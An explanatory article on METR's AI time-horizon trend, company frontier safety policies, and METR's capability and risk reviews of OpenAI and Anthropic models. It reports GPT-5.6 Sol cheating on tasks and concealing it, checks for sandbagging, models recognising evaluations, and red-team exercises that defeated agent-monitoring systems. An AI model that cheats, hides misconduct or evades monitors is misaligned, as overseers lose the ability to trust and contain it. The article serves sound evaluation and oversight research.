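Many people defend the graph by arguing that errors in the human times would not affect the trend. If every human time is too long by a factor of five, so is every horizon, and the doubling time stays the same. Witkin replies that the proportional error probably grows with the length of the task, because expertise saves a larger share of the time on long tasks. If a task recorded as taking t minutes would really take an expert t^0.8 minutes, a one-hour task would take 26 minutes, a 16-hour task would take about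 4 hours, and a measured doubling time of four months would really be five.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, partly addresses this. It carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the results, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable. Their intervals widened by 14%, and accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR used more skilled people on the harder tasks, that could also change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

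Errors in the measured horizons matter more for an upper bound than errors in the trend. A company with a threshold at 16 hours needs to know whether a model's horizon is 10 hours or 23, though the difference may not matter to a forecaster.

Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) questioned the shape of METR's curve in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their statistical models predicted held-out results better than METR's method on all 12 of their measures, and much of the gain came from older AI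 models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising at the same rate as tasks get longer. If there is another range of task lengths over which difficulty barely rises, horizons could jump without much change in ability.

They also found that repeated runs add less information than they seem to. All of a model's runs on the same task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, while the standard method would predict about 60%. Six failures on one long task are therefore much weaker evidence of a limit than one failure on each of six different tasks.

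### Clean tasks and real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Few punish a single mistake, and none involves dealing with other people or agents. Kwa and colleagues rated the tasks on 16 signs of "messiness" and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Witkin notes that no model in the 2025 study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and thinks this should have been the headline result.

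METR replies that performance improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. It also found similar exponential trends outside software, though at very different levels. But it concedes that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

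Clean tasks are a serious problem for anyone using the graph to predict which jobs AI will take over. They are less of a problem for an upper bound, because a test that exaggerates a model's practical ability errs on the side of caution. That holds only if the dangerous work is messy too, and some of it isn't. A hacker, for example, usually knows at once whether a break-in has worked.

### The effect of publishing the measure

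Some critics of METR's work think publishing the graph speeds up the progress it tracks. Investors use it to decide where to put their money. In January 2026, partners at Sequoia, a large venture capital firm, cited METR's data and called the performance of long-horizon agents the one exponential curve to bet on. Company executives have changed strategy because AI might replace whole departments, but The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that the chart does not measure how many jobs AI can displace. The trend could also become a target, as Moore's law did for chipmakers, who invested enough to keep up with it because they feared falling behind.

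The graph has also helped people who want to slow AI down. Nguyen and Fithian credit it with helping to win them support from figures such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders. AI companies have their own tests and would know how fast their models were improving even without METR. The graph plausibly affects investment, but nobody has measured the effect, so it is hard to say whether publishing it does more harm than good. The objection to publishing is weaker for a test tied to a danger threshold, because a company can use the result to decide when to stop.

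### Evidence from inside Anthropic

In late 2026 METR also examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, using internal evidence. Scores on Anthropic's AECI benchmark had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR lacked decisive evidence but thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration.

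This kind of study does not depend on a supply of ever longer tasks, but outsiders cannot easily check it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose where they depended on redacted material. Even the evidence METR saw in full often had several plausible interpretations.

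## Capability limits in company safety policies and risk assessments

A frontier safety policy is a company's published commitment to evaluate and limit severe risks from its most advanced models. METR proposed such policies in 2023, and the first company adopted one that September. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish one, and four more have since done the same. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 policies that companies had published by December 2025.

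| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Full elicitation during tests | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Accountability | 12 |
| Updates to the policy | 12 |

Magic and xAI set thresholds, but METR does not list them among the companies that intend to bring out a model's full ability. Without that commitment, a model could score below the threshold because the company tested it badly.

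### What the companies promise

The thresholds usually concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. OpenAI, for example, rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools they had in 2021. OpenAI must then have security controls while developing the model and safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before releasing it. OpenAI treated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from late 2025, as High in biology and released it with the safeguards it had built for GPT-5, but judged that the model fell short of High in AI self-improvement.

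Most thresholds are descriptions like this one, so someone at the company has to decide whether test results amount to "meaningful" help. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the science is young. METR had asked for something stricter in its 2024 protocol.

Companies also make different promises about elicitation. Anthropic commits to showing that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources cannot get sufficiently useful results from the model, even without its safety training, which is close to METR's idea of an upper bound. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, using the best agent programs available, but its policy describes any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, uses a simpler method. It presumes that its model is below a threshold if the model scores lower on public benchmarks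 than an outside model that is definitely below that threshold.

Anthropic's policy calls for a full retest after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Microsoft reassesses models at least every six months, and Naver aims to do so every three. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, by default every three months.

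Crossing a threshold forces a company to make a decision, but the policies leave it considerable discretion over whether to stop. Meta says that if it cannot reduce the risk from a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario, it will stop developing the model. OpenAI says it will halt development at its top level, "Critical", until it has specified adequate safeguards, but its leadership makes the final decisions on deployment and can accept whatever risk remains. Google DeepMind recommends its strictest security for a model that could replace any team of AI researchers at Google, but adds that the whole field would have to adopt it.

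### Policies that count behaviour

Some policies already cover more than capability. xAI releases a model only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and if its dishonesty rate is below 1 in 2 on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. METR lists xAI among the companies with capability thresholds, but these limits measure propensity, or what a model tends to do. A model that can explain how to make a weapon but reliably refuses to would meet the first limit, although someone who stole the model could train it to stop refusing.

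Google DeepMind considers a model's propensities when it decides whether the risk from automated research is acceptable. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to define risk tiers by capability and allows them to add propensities. Signatories must also define at least one tier that their model has not reached.

Companies can also leave thresholds undefined or change them. In the policy that METR compared, Anthropic declined to set a threshold for cyberattacks in advance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

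### Forecasting instead of testing at release

In January 2025, METR reported that it had found no strong sign of dangerous ability in Claude 3.5 Sonnet or OpenAI's o1, but could not establish robust bounds on what they could do. It warned that testing before release was not enough. In a separate note that month, listed in its *Updates*, METR argued that models can be dangerous before public release. A company may use a new model internally for months, and someone may steal it during that time, so testing in the last weeks before launch comes too late for either risk.

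METR has estimated upper bounds on the capabilities of models that a company might build next. It did this for GPT-5 in August 2025 and for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. The second case is a good example because METR wrote out its whole argument.

METR considered two threat models. In the first, AI speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, or otherwise makes capabilities grow very rapidly. In the second, a model obtains and keeps the resources it needs to run independently of people. METR thought that if AI systems could do neither, the risk of an AI takeover was probably low. It did not assess misuse or the model's alignment. It also left out sabotage of the developer's own work, which it had considered for GPT-5, because it found it increasingly hard to decide which kinds to cover.

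The measured time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. To project it forward, METR resampled its data many times, getting a starting horizon and a growth rate from each sample. It began each projection 60 days before the model's release, in case OpenAI had been using similar models internally, and took the 97.5th percentile of the results.

A rough calculation shows what this does. If t is the time elapsed and d the doubling time, then

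H(t) = H(0) × 2^(t/d).

April 2026 is about seven months after the date 60 days before release. If horizons double every seven months, the measured horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes would grow to 5 hours 24 minutes in that time. If they double every four months, it would grow to about 9 hours. METR's high-percentile estimate, which allowed for a higher starting point and faster growth, was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would give a result below 20 hours, which is more than seven times the measured value.

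METR judged that even 20 hours was too low for either threat. For the first, it argued partly from the time people need to check an AI's work. Suppose an AI writes all of a researcher's code instantly, but the researcher needs a fraction r of the original time to check, correct and understand it. The speedup on that work cannot exceed 1/r. METR put r above 10% in at least some areas, so a tenfold speedup would require agents that people barely need to check. But agents at the projected limit would still fail more than a fifth of the time on day-long tasks.

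The second threat would require a model to keep its resources while police and fraud investigators looked for it. METR noted that agents able to solve hard, hour-long coding problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. It concluded that the takeover risk from OpenAI's models over the next six months was very low, unless progress broke from the trend.

The forecasting step is careful, but comparing the forecast with a dangerous level of capability depends on a judgement about how benchmark scores translate into real harm. The margin also soon looked smaller. Within about three months, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours. The forecast covered only OpenAI and used an older set of tasks, so this result doesn't refute it, but it suggests that such a bound could be useful for at most about six months ahead.

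### What OpenAI had to vouch for

METR checked several ways it might have underestimated the model. Removing seven faulty tasks raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes, and counting cheating as success raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes. Neither change affected the conclusion. Two other agent programs appeared to do worse than METR's own.

METR could not check some other possibilities itself, so it asked OpenAI about them. OpenAI said that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, and that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It also said that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results, and that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. According to OpenAI, it did not rely on the model for critical safety work, and a human oversaw any security-critical task the model performed.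 OpenAI also gave METR confidential information about the assumptions behind the 20-hour limit.

METR did not verify these statements and assumed they were true. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that a similar checklist for GPT-5 had increased its confidence in the results. That is reasonable, since a company has reasons not to lie to an evaluator about specific facts. But the argument is only as sound as OpenAI's answers, and readers cannot check the confidential ones. Although the assessment set alignment aside, it still needed some evidence about how the model behaved, so METR had to look for signs of sandbagging in the model's written reasoning. It found none, though it called this evidence weak.

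### When the tests stopped giving a bound

By June 2026, METR could no longer use this method in the same way, because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR had no reliable time horizon from which to start a forecast. METR instead relied on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol would not fully automate AI research and did not reach the Critical level for self-improvement in OpenAI's policy. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had made the stronger claim that even a tenfold speedup was unlikely.

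METR still tested Sol's capabilities rather than its alignment, because it thought that current models' limited capabilities did more than their alignment to reduce the risk of losing control of them. Sol also cheated and concealed what it had done, but openly enough that OpenAI noticed and told METR. METR found this reassuring, because a company that catches small misdeeds would probably catch worse ones. If a later model behaved much better, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection.

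This reasoning makes good behaviour hard to interpret, because a clean record could mean that a model is safe or that it hides its misconduct well. METR said that evaluators cannot distinguish the two with a traditional test before release. To do so, they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

The same difficulty arose with the capabilities of Anthropic's models. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, chosen to provide a quick upper bound. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not use the tests to bound its capabilities. METR still believed that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, because the results fitted the trend, the model made poor choices in an open-ended research task, and Anthropic had supplied a little supporting evidence.

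Most of the evidence in METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 that September came from the developer, Anthropic (METR, 2026). Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made an employee available for interview, while METR ran only a few tests of its own. Anthropic could also edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Company data can cover abilities that METR's tasks can no longer measure, but an evaluator that relies on it is partly reviewing the company's case instead of testing the model.

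### A survey of 16 employees

METR also reviews the companies' own risk assessments. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. This was an inability argument. Anthropic reasoned that if the model couldn't fully do the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, it couldn't automate AI research, where Anthropic expected to see the earliest warning of automation in other fields.

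Opus 4.6 had already done too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to show a limit, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months given modest improvements to its tools, and the lowest answer available was "<50% chance". Even if all 16 had chosen that answer and judged correctly, the chance that the model had the ability could have been anywhere up to 50%, which is too high for an inability argument to show that the risk is "very low".

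Five of the 16 employees gave other answers at first, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. It reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but pointed out that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. Employees could also tell from the survey's title and wording that its purpose was to help rule the capability in or out. METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their work, because of its earlier experiments with software developers.

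METR also objected that AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it, which a better survey would not have addressed. If models did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction, progress could still become dangerously fast. An upper bound set at full automation does not rule this out.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own evaluations supported this conclusion, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. Months of public use provide good evidence about a released model, but they can't help a company decide whether to release its next one.

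METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option such as "<1% chance". It also recommended using earlier signs of acceleration, such as changes in algorithmic efficiency and research spending. Anthropic had also counted as a "no" an employee who never directly answered the crucial question. METR wrote a second version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct this, but advised readers to use the first. Both versions reached the same conclusion.

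### Past the threshold

The objection about partial automation soon mattered. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered the models Anthropic had in mid-July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration", based on her reading of the company's policy and METR's parallel study of Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports that the study's central estimate was a doubling of the pace of progress, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, but nobody was saying that AI had fully automated the research.

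A company's models can cross an early warning threshold while the risk is still low, because the threshold is meant to be reached before the models become dangerous. But once the models may have crossed it, the company can no longer argue that they are safe on the grounds that they fall below the threshold.

Anthropic's argument about misaligned models had already changed accordingly. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably stop much of the harm that might follow. These claims correspond to the three factors in the inability argument's formula, which are ability, attempt and safeguard failure. Anthropic therefore no longer needs the ability factor to be close to zero, as long as the product of all three is small enough. It does need evidence about how its models behave,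 but it acknowledges that they may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined that argument for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

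### What METR studies now

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes Claude models entering real outside systems during security tests. The models had the ability to do this, and the outcome depended on how they behaved.

METR now describes itself as studying whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It studies what agents can do, and now also whether they might act in ways no human intended and whether people could detect and contain those actions.

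METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers have evaluators examine their internal incidents and consider whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. Evaluators would also assess whether a company's agents could get away with serious harm and how much AI is speeding up the company's research. No company in METR's 2025 comparison promised all of this in its policy, and none of it can be done in a short test just before release.

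METR has begun to test containment directly. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents, finishing in March 2026. In October, METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with someone from Redwood Research. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities.
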